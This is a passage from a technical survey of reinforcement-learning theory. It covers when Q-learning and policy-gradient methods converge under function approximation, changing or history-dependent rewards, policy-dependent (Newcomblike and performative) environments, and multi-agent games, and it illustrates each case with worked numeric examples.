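Deep Q-networks also compute their targets from an older copy of the weights, called the target network, which is refreshed now and then. If the learner fits each frozen set of targets completely, it carries out projected value iteration, which is value iteration with a projection after every sweep. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lee and Lim, 2026) shows that this can help or hurt convergence. In a problem with one state, one action, no reward and a feature of 10, ordinary Q-learning with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5 multiplies the weight by −4 in each update, while projected value iteration multiplies it by 0.9. A step size below 0.2 would also have prevented this divergence. In the paper's other example, two states have the features 1 and −10, and the averaged Q-learning update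 reaches the solution in one step, while projected value iteration multiplies the weight by about −4. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) gives a condition for convergence based on the joint spectral radius, the growth rate used earlier to analyse constant step sizes.

The original proof still works if every estimate is an average of other values, as when a designer groups similar states and stores one number per group, because averaging can't increase the largest error. *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation* (2026) credits this principle to Gordon. The limit can still be far from Q*. Suppose a designer groups Home and Away into one state, and the agent chooses every action by coin toss. Staying pays 1.5 on average, so the entry for staying converges to 15 and the entry for moving to 13.5. The greedy policy therefore always stays, and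 from Home it earns 10 instead of 18.

### Bounded, but possibly in the wrong place

Whether linear Q-learning could be stable without such strong conditions was an open question for three decades. Meyn (2023), in *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism*, proved that the weights stay bounded, and that the projected equation has a solution, if the agent acts at random with a small probability ε and otherwise follows a softmax rule that scales the estimates down as the weights grow. The scaling keeps large weights from making the softmax choice nearly deterministic.

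The resulting policy is nearly greedy, and Q-learning's target also assumes greedy choices, so the data are nearly on-policy and a version of the TD argument applies. The tabular theorem sets no upper limit on ε, but Meyn's proof requires ε to be below (1 − γ)²/((1 − γ)² + γ²), which is 1.2% for γ = 0.9 and about 0.01% for γ = 0.99.

Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, added a rate by showing that, under this kind of policy, the average squared size of the weights is at most a constant plus a term that depends on the starting weights and dies out over time. They also proved that the tabular version reaches Q* with a similar softmax policy. In their test on Baird's counterexample, the weights stayed bounded. However, they describe every transition in that test as leading to state 7, so a run without restarts would soon update only state 7, which causes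 no divergence by itself. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by the same researchers, extended the rate from averages to individual runs, with probability 1. They think boundedness is usually the best one can hope for without strong assumptions about the problem.

Weights can stay bounded without converging. With linear SARSA, for example, they can keep moving around inside a region whatever the step sizes. For Q-learning with Meyn's kind of exploration, Mehta and Meyn prove that a single weight converges to some solution. The theory does not rule out endless cycling when there are two weights.

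Mehta and Meyn also show that the learner can settle on the wrong solution even if the right weights exist. Their example has two states, two actions, γ = 0.75 and costs to minimise. It uses two features, one of which is Q*. With ε = 0.1%, the projected equation has two solutions, both stable. They started 500 runs from a point chosen so that about half would end at each. Calculating from their numbers gives an expected cost of 6.56 from one of the states for the greedy policy at the worse solution, compared with 2.92 for the optimal policy.

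If the agent in this example explores completely at random, the only solution is the one that gives Q*, and learning reaches it. More exploration therefore helps here, although Meyn's stability proof requires very little. Mehta and Meyn say no theory explains this success, and suggest running the algorithm several times and keeping the best policy.

Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Kane and colleagues that finding an optimal policy is NP-hard even if Q* is exactly linear in the given features. No efficient algorithm can therefore solve all such problems unless NP-hard problems have efficient solutions, which most computer scientists doubt. Existing proofs for Q-learning with neural networks apply to a modified algorithm or add assumptions, such as that the behaviour policy is already close to optimal.

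### What policy-gradient theorems guarantee

Developers mostly train current language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the parameters θ of the policy directly. If J is the expected return of an episode and G is the return that the agent observes, the policy-gradient theorem states that

∇J(θ) = E[ G · Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t|s_t) ].

The learner can therefore estimate the gradient from sampled episodes, and following that estimate makes the actions in high-return episodes more likely. The formula contains no maximum over next actions, and the argument doesn't rely on a contraction or on repeated visits to every state. Standard results show that the gradient goes to zero if J is smooth, the gradient estimates are unbiased with bounded variance, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The policy then usually ends near a local optimum, where no small change improves it.

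A local optimum can be poor. Suppose an agent in Home and Away starts at Home, always stays there, and would stay or go with equal probability if it were ever Away. At Home, staying is worth 10 and going is worth 9, so going slightly more often lowers the return. Changing what the agent would do when Away has no effect, because it never gets there. Its policy is therefore a local optimum with a return of 10, while the best possible return is 18. This is true whenever the agent's probability of staying when Away is below about 0.70.

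Mehta and Meyn think actor-critic methods, which combine a policy gradient with learned value estimates, have a far stronger theory than Q-learning does. They add that the versions popular today reduce noise in ways that make the gradient estimates biased, whereas the original theory relied on unbiased estimates.

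## What happens when rewards change over time or depend on history?

If rewards drift for a while and then settle, Q-learning still converges to the correct Q-values. If rewards never settle, the Q-values may keep changing. If rewards depend on the past, the Q-values can still converge, but what they converge to may depend on how the agent explored. If rewards depend on the agent's own policy, Q-learning can only settle on a policy that is optimal in the conditions that policy creates, and a much better policy may exist.

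### Rewards that drift and then settle

Suppose the average reward for each state-action pair changes over time but approaches a final value. Let c_t be the largest distance, at time t, between any of these averages and its final value. The changing rewards then bias each new Q-learning target by at most c_t. The lemma of Singh and colleagues allows any bias that shrinks to zero, so the Q-table converges to Q* for the final rewards. Transition probabilities may also change over time, as long as they approach final values.

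The lemma doesn't bound how long convergence takes, and a learner with small steps recovers slowly from a change in reward. In the problem with one state and one action at γ = 0.9, suppose the entry is at its correct value of 20 after 1,000 updates with a reward of 2. If the reward then drops permanently to 1, the correct value becomes 10. With step size 1/n, the error takes about a million updates to halve, whereas with 1/(1 + 0.1n) it halves by update 2,010.

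### Rewards that never settle

An example with one state and γ = 0 shows what can go wrong. Action A's reward alternates between 2 and 0 in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, while action B's reward is always 1. The learner updates both Q-values in every round, with step size 1/n in round n, so each Q-value is the average of that action's rewards so far.

| Block | A pays | Rounds so far | Estimate for A at the end of the block |
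|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 1.43 |
| 4 | 0 | 15 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 2 | 31 | 1.35 |
| 6 | 0 | 63 | 0.67 |

The estimate keeps swinging between about 2/3 and 4/3. It crosses 1 about a third of the way through each long block, so the greedy choice flips in every block. The step sizes meet the Robbins-Monro conditions and the learner tries both actions infinitely often; the only assumption that fails is that rewards don't change.

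The greedy learner still does fairly well here. By the end of each long block, it has earned about as much as it would have by always choosing A or always choosing B, whichever is better up to then, which is 4/3 per round after a block of 2s and 1 per round after a block of 0s. With a constant step size of 0.1, the learner does even better. It chooses wrongly only in about the first seven rounds of each long block, so it earns about 5/3 and 4/3 per round at those points.

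When rewards change faster, a greedy learner that uses plain averages can do badly. Suppose A gives a reward of ½ and B gives 0 in the first round. From then on, whichever action has the higher average gives 0 and the other gives 1. The greedy learner gets no reward after the first round, while always choosing A, or always choosing B, gives about ½ per round.

### Changes that stay small

If the problem always stays close to one fixed base problem, Q-learning's table stays close to that problem's Q*. Szita, Takács and Lőrincz (2002), in *Q-learning in Generalized ε-MDPs*, proved this for changing transition probabilities and fixed average rewards. For each state-action pair, the differences from the base probabilities, added up over the next states, may come to at most ε. The error of the table is then eventually at most

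2γMε/(1 − γ),

where M is the gap between the highest and lowest entries of Q*. In Home and Away, M is 3.8, so the bound is 68.4ε. The greedy choice at Home is safe if ε is below about 0.0058.

Csáji and Monostori (2008), in *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments*, let the rewards change as well. They require only that the changes eventually stay within ε for the transitions and δ for the rewards, so any finite number of larger deviations does no lasting harm. Their bound on the eventual error is

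4d/(1 − γ), with d = εγG/(1 − γ)² + δ/(1 − γ),

where G is the largest reward of the base problem in absolute value. As ε and δ go to zero, the bound does too, which gives the ordinary convergence theorem again.

The bound is loose for Q-learning. If only the rewards change and γ = 0.9, it equals 400δ, whereas the shrinking argument from the convergence proof gives δ/(1 − γ), or 10δ. The difference arises because Csáji and Monostori's theorem covers contractions in general, and alternating between two contractions can produce much larger errors than applying either one alone. They give an example of two functions with fixed points 1 and −1, each of which multiplies distances by 0.9. Applying them in turn, starting from 0, gives 1.9, −3.61, 5.15 and so on, with the values approaching a swing between 19 and −19.

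Whatever the current rewards are, raising an entry in a value table never lowers an entry in its Bellman update. So if the rewards always stay between a low version and a high version, a table that starts between the optimal values for those two versions stays between them, apart from sampling noise.

Csáji and Monostori also show that changing the discount factor has the same effect on the optimal values as a change of rewards. For example, adding half the next state's optimal value at γ = 0.9 to each reward lets a learner that uses γ = 0.4 find the γ = 0.9 values of Home and Away. The rewards become 10 for staying Home, 10 for going, 12 for staying Away and 9 for returning. The optimal values at γ = 0.4 are then 18 and 20, as before, and going is still better than staying Home by 0.8. The same theorem therefore covers a discount factor that changes during learning.

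### Doing as well as the best fixed policy

When rewards can change arbitrarily, there may be no single table of values for the learner to converge to. Researchers then often measure regret, which is the reward that the best fixed policy in hindsight would have collected minus the reward that the learner collected.

*Online Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2009) gives an algorithm whose average regret per step goes to zero even if an adversary chooses the rewards. Unlike Q-learning, it requires the learner to know the transition probabilities and to see the full reward function for each step afterward, including the rewards of actions it did not take.

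1. Each state has its own weighted-majority algorithm, which keeps a weight for each action and chooses actions in proportion to their weights. Together, these choices form a policy.
2. After each step, the learner computes the relative Q-values of this policy for the latest rewards.
3. In each state, it increases the weights of actions with high Q-values more than the others.

Running a separate algorithm in each state is enough because a fixed policy's average reward minus the learner's equals the learner's shortfall in Q-value relative to the fixed policy, averaged over the states that the fixed policy visits. Since the transitions don't change, the fixed policy visits the states in the same proportions at all times, so low regret in every state implies low regret overall.

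Another difficulty is that the current state depends on earlier policies. The weights change slowly, so the distribution of states has time to catch up. How long this takes depends on the mixing time τ, which measures how fast the process forgets where it started under any policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, the average regret after T steps is at most

4τ²√(ln m / T) + √(3τ ln m / T) + 4τ/T,

where m is the number of actions. The number of states doesn't appear in it. Treating every policy as a separate candidate would give a bound that grows with the number of states, and the learner would have to track mⁿ policies for n states.

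This result assumes a unichain MDP, so it doesn't cover Home and Away. Suppose instead that on each step, with probability 0.1, a coin toss decides the next state. Then τ is about 9.5, and the bound on average regret falls below 0.1 only after about nine million steps.

If the agent sees only the rewards it receives, learning is slower. *Online Markov decision processes under bandit feedback* gives an algorithm whose total regret grows as T^(2/3)(ln T)^(1/3), again with known transitions. Ignoring the logarithm, cutting average regret tenfold takes 1,000 times as many steps, compared with 100 times when the agent sees all the rewards. Even-dar, Kakade and Mansour (2004), in *Experts in a Markov Decision Process*, proved that the problem becomes computationally hard if the transitions change over time as well as the rewards.

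A learner can have low regret without following the changes. In the example with blocks, the best fixed action earns between 1 and 4/3 per round, so a learner with no regret can earn less than one with a constant step size.

### Rewards that depend on the past

Suppose staying Away gives a reward of 5 the first time after each arrival, and 0 after that until the agent leaves and comes back. The reward now depends on more than the current state and action, so the two-state version of Home and Away is no longer an MDP.

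Adding one bit of memory to the state fixes this. Splitting Away into "just arrived" and "already stayed" makes the reward depend only on the current state and action again, so the convergence theorem applies unchanged to the larger set of states. The best policy is to go to Away, stay once, return Home and repeat, which is worth about 16.6 from Home.

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove described a general version of this repair in 1996. They wrote rewards for behaviour over time as formulas in a temporal logic, and built a larger MDP whose states also record the history needed to evaluate the formulas. Reward machines, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, do this with a small automaton. The automaton changes state as events happen, and its current state determines which reward applies. Q-learning on pairs of environment state and automaton state converges under the usual conditions.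 However, an automaton with ten states makes the Q-table up to ten times as large, and the designer must know which parts of the history to track.

### Learning when the state hides something

Without the memory bit, the agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the true state has the Markov property but the agent sees only part of it. Q-learning can still treat what the agent sees as the state.

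In the example, suppose the agent explores with a fixed policy that stays Away with probability p each time it is there. Each visit to Away then includes an average of p/(1 − p) stays, and an average of p stays per visit pay 5. The average reward for staying is therefore 5(1 − p), and Q-learning converges to the table for a two-state MDP with that reward.

| Probability of staying when Away | Average reward for staying Away | Learned greedy policy | Learned value of Home | True return from Home |
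|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | Go, then stay Away | 22.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | Stay Home; return if Away | 10 | 10 |

Both tables converge, and the way the agent explored determines which policy it learns. If it explored by tossing a coin, it learns a policy worse than staying Home, and its table overstates that policy's value fivefold. The learned policy switches at p ≈ 0.78. Both policies earn far less than the 16.6 that an agent with one bit of memory can earn.

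In 1994, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan proved a general convergence result for Q-learning that uses only the latest observation. According to *Q-Learning for MDPs with General Spaces* (2021), the main condition is that the hidden state has a unique long-run distribution under a random exploration policy that gives every action a positive probability. The paper adds that even when convergence is certain, it isn't obvious what the limiting values are or whether they mean anything.

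*Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments* (2022) identifies the limit for an agent that summarises its whole history in a finite state s and follows a fixed randomised policy. Under an ergodicity assumption, which makes long-run averages independent of the starting point, the table converges to the unique solution of

Q(s,a) = r̄(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ q(s′|s,a) max_a′ Q(s′,a′).

This is the Bellman equation, with rewards r̄ and transition probabilities q averaged over the histories that lead to the same s. In the example, 5(1 − p) is one such average. The behaviour policy affects the limit because it determines how often each history occurs.

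A longer memory makes the averages less misleading. In *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs*, Kara and Yüksel (2021) let the agent use its last few observations and actions as its state. They prove that Q-learning then converges to values that depend on the hidden state's long-run distribution under exploration. The learned policy is nearly optimal if the problem has filter stability, which means that old information gradually stops affecting the agent's estimate of the hidden state. In the example, remembering only the previous state is enough, because the agent has just arrived if and only if it was Home one step earlier. Their 2023 paper, *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments*, extends the proof to a wide class of ergodic processes.

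In some history-dependent problems, the agent doesn't need any memory. Suppose that going from Home sometimes leads Away with no reward, as before, and sometimes gives a reward of 1.8 and leaves the agent at Home. The outcome depends on the agent's history in some complicated way. Both outcomes are worth 18, since 0.9 × 20 = 18 and 1.8 + 0.9 × 18 = 18. The Q-values therefore depend only on the current state and action, even though the transitions and rewards depend on history. For any history, the average evidence computed from Q* equals Q*, so the contraction inequality still holds and Q-learning converges.

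Majeed and Hutter proved a general theorem of this kind in 2018. Majeed's 2021 thesis, *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrates it on an example with history-dependent dynamics and notes that the behaviour policy doesn't directly affect this convergence result. In other problems, the best memoryless policy may have to randomise or change over time, which the greedy policy for a fixed Q-table doesn't do.

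### Rewards that depend on the learner's own policy

In the example of the single reward after each arrival, the average reward for staying Away is 5(1 − p), which depends on the agent's own policy. If the agent acts on its table while it learns, each change in the table changes the rewards, and staying Away seems to be worth less the more often the agent does it.

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied problems where rewards and transitions depend directly on the policy. In one of their examples, a self-driving car always drives carefully. Other drivers learn that they can cut it off, so careful driving works less well than it did in a trial where nobody knew what the car would do.

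The name comes from Newcomb's Problem, a puzzle from decision theory. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing a small sum. A predictor has filled the closed box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor knows the agent's probabilities but not the outcome of its random choices. If the agent takes only the closed box with probability p, the rewards are as follows.

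| Action | Reward | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10 with probability p, otherwise 0 | 10p |
| Take both boxes | 15 with probability p, otherwise 5 | 10p + 5 |

Taking both boxes gives 5 more reward than taking one, whatever the probability p that the agent takes one box. But the agent's expected reward under its own policy is 5 + 5p, which is highest when it always takes one box. That policy earns 10 per round, compared with 5 for always taking both.

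A value-based learner can't settle on the better policy, taking one box, if it keeps exploring. While it takes one box, it occasionally tries taking both and receives 15. Its estimated value for taking both boxes then becomes higher, so it switches, and its reward falls to 5. When it now tries taking one box, it receives 0, so it doesn't switch back.

Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this. A policy is strongly ratifiable if, in every state, it takes only actions that have the highest Q-value when the agent follows that policy. If a learner becomes greedy in the limit, and its Q-values become accurate whenever its policy converges, then its policy can converge only to a strongly ratifiable one. This is because the rewards settle when the policy converges, so the table approaches the true Q-values for that policy. If the policy kept taking an action that was worse than another,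 that action's Q-value in the table would eventually be lower, and a greedy learner would stop taking it.

If the learner explores each action only finitely often, it only has to meet a weaker condition, that all the actions it takes have equal value. Every deterministic policy, including always taking one box, meets this condition.

Bell and colleagues prove that a strongly ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. Their example is Death in Damascus, in which an agent chooses between two cities, and Death, who can predict the agent's probabilities, goes to the city that the agent is more likely to choose. They model this by setting the reward for choosing a city to 10 times the probability that the agent chooses the other one. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the optimal one, is to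 choose each city with probability 1/2, for an expected reward of 5. An ε-greedy learner with vanishing exploration always gives one city nearly all the probability, so it never follows the ratifiable policy, and its own policy cannot converge.

Learners that use a softmax rule such as Boltzmann exploration can learn to randomize between actions. Bell and colleagues tested them on a version of the problem in which the two cities give different rewards and the best policy picks one city two thirds of the time. The learners reliably found that policy if their choices became greedy slowly enough.

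Slow cooling doesn't always help. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions whose only ratifiable policy is to choose each with equal probability. Whenever a softmax learner gets close to that policy, its updates push it away on average. They prove that, with probability 1, the learner's policy does not converge, as long as it explores every action infinitely often and meets some conditions on its step sizes and action probabilities.

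Bell and colleagues also ran experiments on rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copies the agent's policy, where the reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. An ε-greedy learner cycled through the three moves, and each cycle took longer than the last. Its Q-values were simple averages of all past rewards, so, as with the blocks of doubling length, new rewards took longer and longer to outweigh the old ones. They believe that neither the learner's policy nor the fraction of time it spends on each move ever converges, but they haven't proved it.

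### Retraining after the environment responds

Research on performative reinforcement learning studies the same problem from the designer's side. The designer deploys a policy, the environment changes in response, and the designer trains a new policy in the changed environment. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) call a policy performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment it creates, which is essentially ratifiability. A performatively optimal policy has the highest return when each policy is evaluated in the environment it creates.

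One example has one state and two actions, a and b. If the policy takes action a with probability θ, the reward is ½ − εθ for a and ½ + εθ for b, where ε is small and positive. Always taking b is stable and gives a reward of ½ per step. Taking action a with probability ¼ gives a higher average reward, ½ + ε/8 per step, but isn't stable, because b has a higher reward than a under that policy.

Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the environment responds smoothly and the designer adds a strong enough penalty to the objective. The penalty is λ/2 times the sum of the squared discounted visit counts of all state-action pairs, so it favours policies that spread their visits. With two states and γ = 0.9, if only the rewards respond and their sensitivity to the policy is 0.01, the theorem requires λ to be above about 6,800. For a problem the size of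 Home and Away, the penalty is then at least 85,000, compared with returns of at most 20, so the rewards would have little effect on the trained policy. The theorem's condition is therefore far too strict to help a designer choose λ.

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, aim for the optimal policy instead of a stable one. Their algorithm estimates how the return changes with the policy by comparing the returns of slightly different policies, each in the environment it creates. This estimate includes the environment's response, which ordinary retraining ignores. They prove that the algorithm reaches a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time. The proof assumes that the environment responds smoothly, that every policy visits every state often enough, and that the penalty is strong compared with the environment's response.

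If the environment can respond abruptly, there may be no stable policy. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, therefore considers mixtures, in which the designer draws a policy at random for each episode and the environment responds to that policy. A mixture is globally stable if no single policy would have done better on average in the same environments. It is locally stable if this holds to first order, counting deviations only in states the deployed policies visit. Mandal's algorithm runs a weight-updating method in each state, much like the one for changing rewards, and reaches local stability at a rate of 1/√T, however abruptly the environment responds.

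Global stability is harder because the transitions change with the policy. Even-Dar and colleagues' argument assumed that a fixed comparison policy visits the states in constant proportions, which no longer holds. Mandal gives an example that has a locally stable mixture, but where every mixture falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount. If the transitions vary only within a limited range, his second algorithm achieves global stability up to an error that depends on this range. He also proves that no algorithm that learns only from sampled episodes can remove this error entirely.

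Local stability is a weak guarantee even when nothing responds to the policy. In Home and Away, always staying Home is a poor local optimum where policy-gradient methods can get stuck, and it is also locally stable.

Mixing actions doesn't help in Newcomb's Problem. Taking both boxes gives 5 more reward whatever the policy, so the only stable policy is to always take both.

### Reward models that change during training

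Developers of language models often score the policy's outputs with a reward model, a network trained on human judgements of outputs. They may retrain it while the policy is still learning. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described updating their reward model and policy about once a week with new human feedback. In *RL Tango* (2025), Zha and colleagues alternately trained a model that writes solutions and a model that checks them.

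The policy then faces rewards that change over time. If the developers retrain the reward model on the policy's outputs, the rewards also depend on the policy. The analogue of a performatively stable policy is one that is optimal for the reward model trained on that policy's outputs. The convergence theorems above don't show that this retraining reaches such a policy, because they assume finite tables and these systems use neural networks.

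## What happens when several agents learn at once?

When several agents learn in the same environment, each agent's rewards and transitions change as the others change their policies, so the convergence theorem for Q-learning does not apply. Play may cycle forever, settle on an equilibrium, or settle on something else. Convergence proofs exist, but each restricts the game or the learners.

### A target that moves with the other learners

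With two agents in the Home and Away example, staying Home still pays 1. Staying Away pays 2 to an agent that is alone there, but 0.5 to each if both are there. If the other agent always stays Home, going Away is worth 18 and is the best choice. If the other agent always stays Away, going is worth 8.1 and staying Home is worth 10.

Q* exists in both cases because the other agent's policy is fixed. A player whose opponents keep stationary policies faces an ordinary MDP, as *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (2023) notes. When the other agent learns too, Q* changes with that agent's policy. Two agents that learn at the same pace may go Away together, find it crowded, return together, and then find Away empty.

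If the other agents' policies converge, the disturbance fades and the lemma of Singh and colleagues applies again. Each table then converges to the Q-values for the others' final policies, provided the learner's state includes everything that the others react to. A learner that becomes greedy in the limit ends up with a best reply to the others. So if all the policies converge, which this argument does not prove, they form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own policy.

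### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The matcher wins 1 from the mismatcher if the sides are the same and loses 1 if they differ. If both show heads, the mismatcher does better by switching to tails. The matcher then does better by switching to tails, the mismatcher by switching back to heads, and the matcher by switching back to heads, so both show heads again. The only equilibrium is for both to show each side with probability ½.

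As in Death in Damascus, the policies of ε-greedy learners with fading exploration can't converge here.

The cycle appears with two greedy Q-learners that have γ = 0 and step size 1/n. After each round, each learner updates its entries for both heads and tails, including the side it didn't show, so each entry is the average reward that side would have earned so far. Both learners start with heads and repeat their last choice if their entries tie.

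| Rounds | Matcher shows | Mismatcher shows | Winner of every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Heads | Matcher |
| 2–3 | Heads | Tails | Mismatcher |
| 4–7 | Tails | Tails | Matcher |
| 8–13 | Tails | Heads | Mismatcher |
| 14–21 | Heads | Heads | Matcher |
| 22–31 | Heads | Tails | Mismatcher |

Apart from the first, each run is two rounds longer than the one before. After a million rounds, a run lasts about 2,000 rounds, and each learner has shown heads in 50% of all rounds, to within about 0.1 percentage points. Average play therefore converges to the equilibrium, but current play never does. A copy of a learner's latest policy would always show the same side.

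In fictitious play, which Brown introduced in 1951, each player replies to the opponent's average past play. Robinson proved the same year that average play converges to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss.

### Learners with a common goal

Tan (1993) studied Q-learning agents that hunt prey in a grid. He compared independent agents, which treat the others as part of the environment, with agents that share observations, experience or learned policies. Sharing experience or policies sped up learning. On tasks that needed two hunters, agents that shared information eventually did much better than independent agents, although they could learn more slowly at first.

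Independent learners can also settle on a poor equilibrium when their interests agree completely. Claus and Boutilier (1998) used the following game, in which both players receive the same reward.

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 | Column plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Row plays 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Row plays 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

While both players explore at random, action 3 has the highest average reward for each, so both start by choosing it and get 5. Row's best reply is then action 2, which gives 6. Column's best reply to that is action 2, which gives 7. They stop there because either player would get less by changing alone, although both would get 11 if they switched to action 1 together. Claus and Boutilier found that this could also happen to learners that observe each other's actions.

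### Games in which averages do not settle

Shapley (1964) showed that fictitious play can fail to converge outside zero-sum games. In a version of his example, two players, Row and Column, each choose 1, 2 or 3. Row earns 1 if the numbers are equal. Column earns 1 if its number is one higher than Row's, with 1 counting as one higher than 3. All other payoffs are 0, and the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each number with probability ⅓.

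Fictitious play goes through the same six pairs of choices in a fixed order. Each run eventually lasts about 1.47 times as long as the one before, so the latest run makes up about 32% of all rounds when it ends, and the averages keep swinging. In matching pennies, the runs grow too slowly to keep the averages swinging. The players do better in the cycle than at the equilibrium, because exactly one of them earns 1 in each round, while their combined payoff at the equilibrium averages ⅔.

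Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) found chaos in a model of rock-paper-scissors in which two players adjust the frequencies of their moves by reinforcement learning. In zero-sum versions, the frequencies could follow a regular or a chaotic path depending on where they started. On a chaotic path, a tiny change in the starting frequencies eventually leads to a very different path.

If all players use the low-regret methods for changing rewards, their average joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, in which no player would have gained by committing to one fixed action. This condition is weaker than Nash equilibrium, and the guarantee covers only average play. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, point out that these averages can converge even when day-to-day play diverges, cycles or is chaotic.

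### What no learning rule can do

Two theorems show that whole classes of learning rules must fail in some games. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003) covers deterministic rules in continuous time, under which each player's mixed strategy (its probabilities for the actions) changes smoothly. The change depends only on the current strategies and the player's own payoffs, so the rules are uncoupled, meaning that they don't use the other players' payoffs. No such rule is guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium.

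Milionis and colleagues drop the restriction on information. Their players may know everyone's payoffs, but the learning rule must be deterministic, continuous and memoryless, so that the current strategies alone determine the next ones. They use a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed, six-sided loop inside a four-dimensional space of strategies that has no holes. A continuous rule can't move the whole space onto that loop, for much the same reason that a disc can't be shrunk onto its rim without tearing. So under any such rule, play from some starting points doesn't end at an equilibrium.

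Games like this one are rare, and for nearly all others Milionis and colleagues construct a rule that converges, but constructing it takes exponential time unless P = PPAD. PPAD is a class of problems that includes computing Nash equilibria, and most computer scientists doubt that fast algorithms exist for all of them. For a set of games that isn't negligibly small, no rule in the class converges even to approximate equilibria in which each player could gain at most about 0.09 by switching strategies, with payoffs between 0 and 1. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) conjectures that if every game had a convergent rule whose steps are easy to compute, then P = PPAD.

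Neither theorem covers Q-learning directly, because Q-learners explore at random and their tables are a form of memory. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2006) that uncoupled players who experiment at random and remember the last two periods can reach a pure equilibrium (one without randomising) with probability 1 whenever one exists. Each player repeats its action if no player changed action between the two periods and its own action was a best reply. Otherwise it picks an action at random. This is in effect a random search, which can take very long when there are many players or actions.

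### Minimax-Q and Nash-Q

One way to get a convergence proof is to change the update so that it no longer depends on what the other agent currently does. Littman's minimax-Q (1994) does this for two-player zero-sum Markov games, which are MDPs where both players' actions determine the reward and the next state. The learner keeps an entry Q(s,a,o) for each combination of its own action a and the opponent's action o. It values a state by the best average reward it can guarantee there against any reply:

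val Q(s) = max_π min_o Σ_a π(a) Q(s,a,o),

where π is a mixed strategy. The update replaces the maximum in Q-learning with this value:

Q(s,a,o) ← Q(s,a,o) + α [ r + γ val Q(s′) − Q(s,a,o) ].

The operator is still a contraction. If two tables differ by at most d in every entry, a strategy that guarantees v under one guarantees at least v − d under the other, because an average of entries changes by at most d. The best guaranteed values therefore differ by at most d, just as the maxima do in single-agent Q-learning, and discounting shrinks the difference to at most γd. The rest of the Q-learning proof still holds, as long as every combination of state and joint action occurs infinitely often.

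In matching pennies, minimax-Q learns Q-values of 1 and −1 and computes from them the strategy of playing heads and tails with probability ½ each. It keeps playing this strategy even against an opponent that always shows heads, so it averages 0, whereas a Q-learner would learn to win every round. However, minimax-Q's policies are hard to exploit. Littman tested both methods on a simple soccer game and trained a challenger against each finished policy. The minimax-Q policies won more than a third of their games against these challengers, and the Q-learning policies won none.

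Hu and Wellman's Nash-Q extends the idea to games that are not zero-sum. The learner keeps a table for every player and values a state by its payoff at a Nash equilibrium of the one-step game that the tables define in that state. A small change in the tables can make this value jump. Suppose two agents each cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and cooperating against a defector gives 0. If defecting against a cooperator gives 2.99, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium worth 3. If it gives 3.01, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, worth 1. A change of 0.02 in the entries can therefore change the value by 2, so the operator is not a contraction in general.

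Hu and Wellman's 2003 proof rules out such jumps by assuming one of two conditions. Either every one-step game that arises during learning has an outcome that is best for all players at once, or every one has an equilibrium at which each player gains if the others deviate. The learners must also use that kind of equilibrium throughout. These conditions must hold for the tables at every step of learning, so a designer can hardly check them in advance.

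### Making the environment change slowly

Other methods keep each agent's table limited to its own actions and control how fast the agents' policies change.

Leslie and Collins (2005) studied learners that use a softmax rule and divide each step size by the probability of the chosen action, so that on average each action's value changes as if the learner had updated all of them. In two-player zero-sum games and two-player games with identical rewards, play converges with probability 1 to a Nash distribution, where each player's strategy is the softmax response to the other's. In matching pennies this is the ½–½ equilibrium, and the players' current strategies converge to it. In other games, the limit generally differs from a Nash equilibrium because the players never stop choosing worse actions.

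Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, divide time into long phases. Each agent keeps one policy during a phase, apart from some random exploration, so the others face an almost fixed MDP and can learn accurate Q-values. At the end of a phase, an agent whose policy is not close to a best reply switches to a better one with some probability and otherwise keeps the old one. This inertia prevents the two agents in the crowded Home and Away from moving back and forth together forever.

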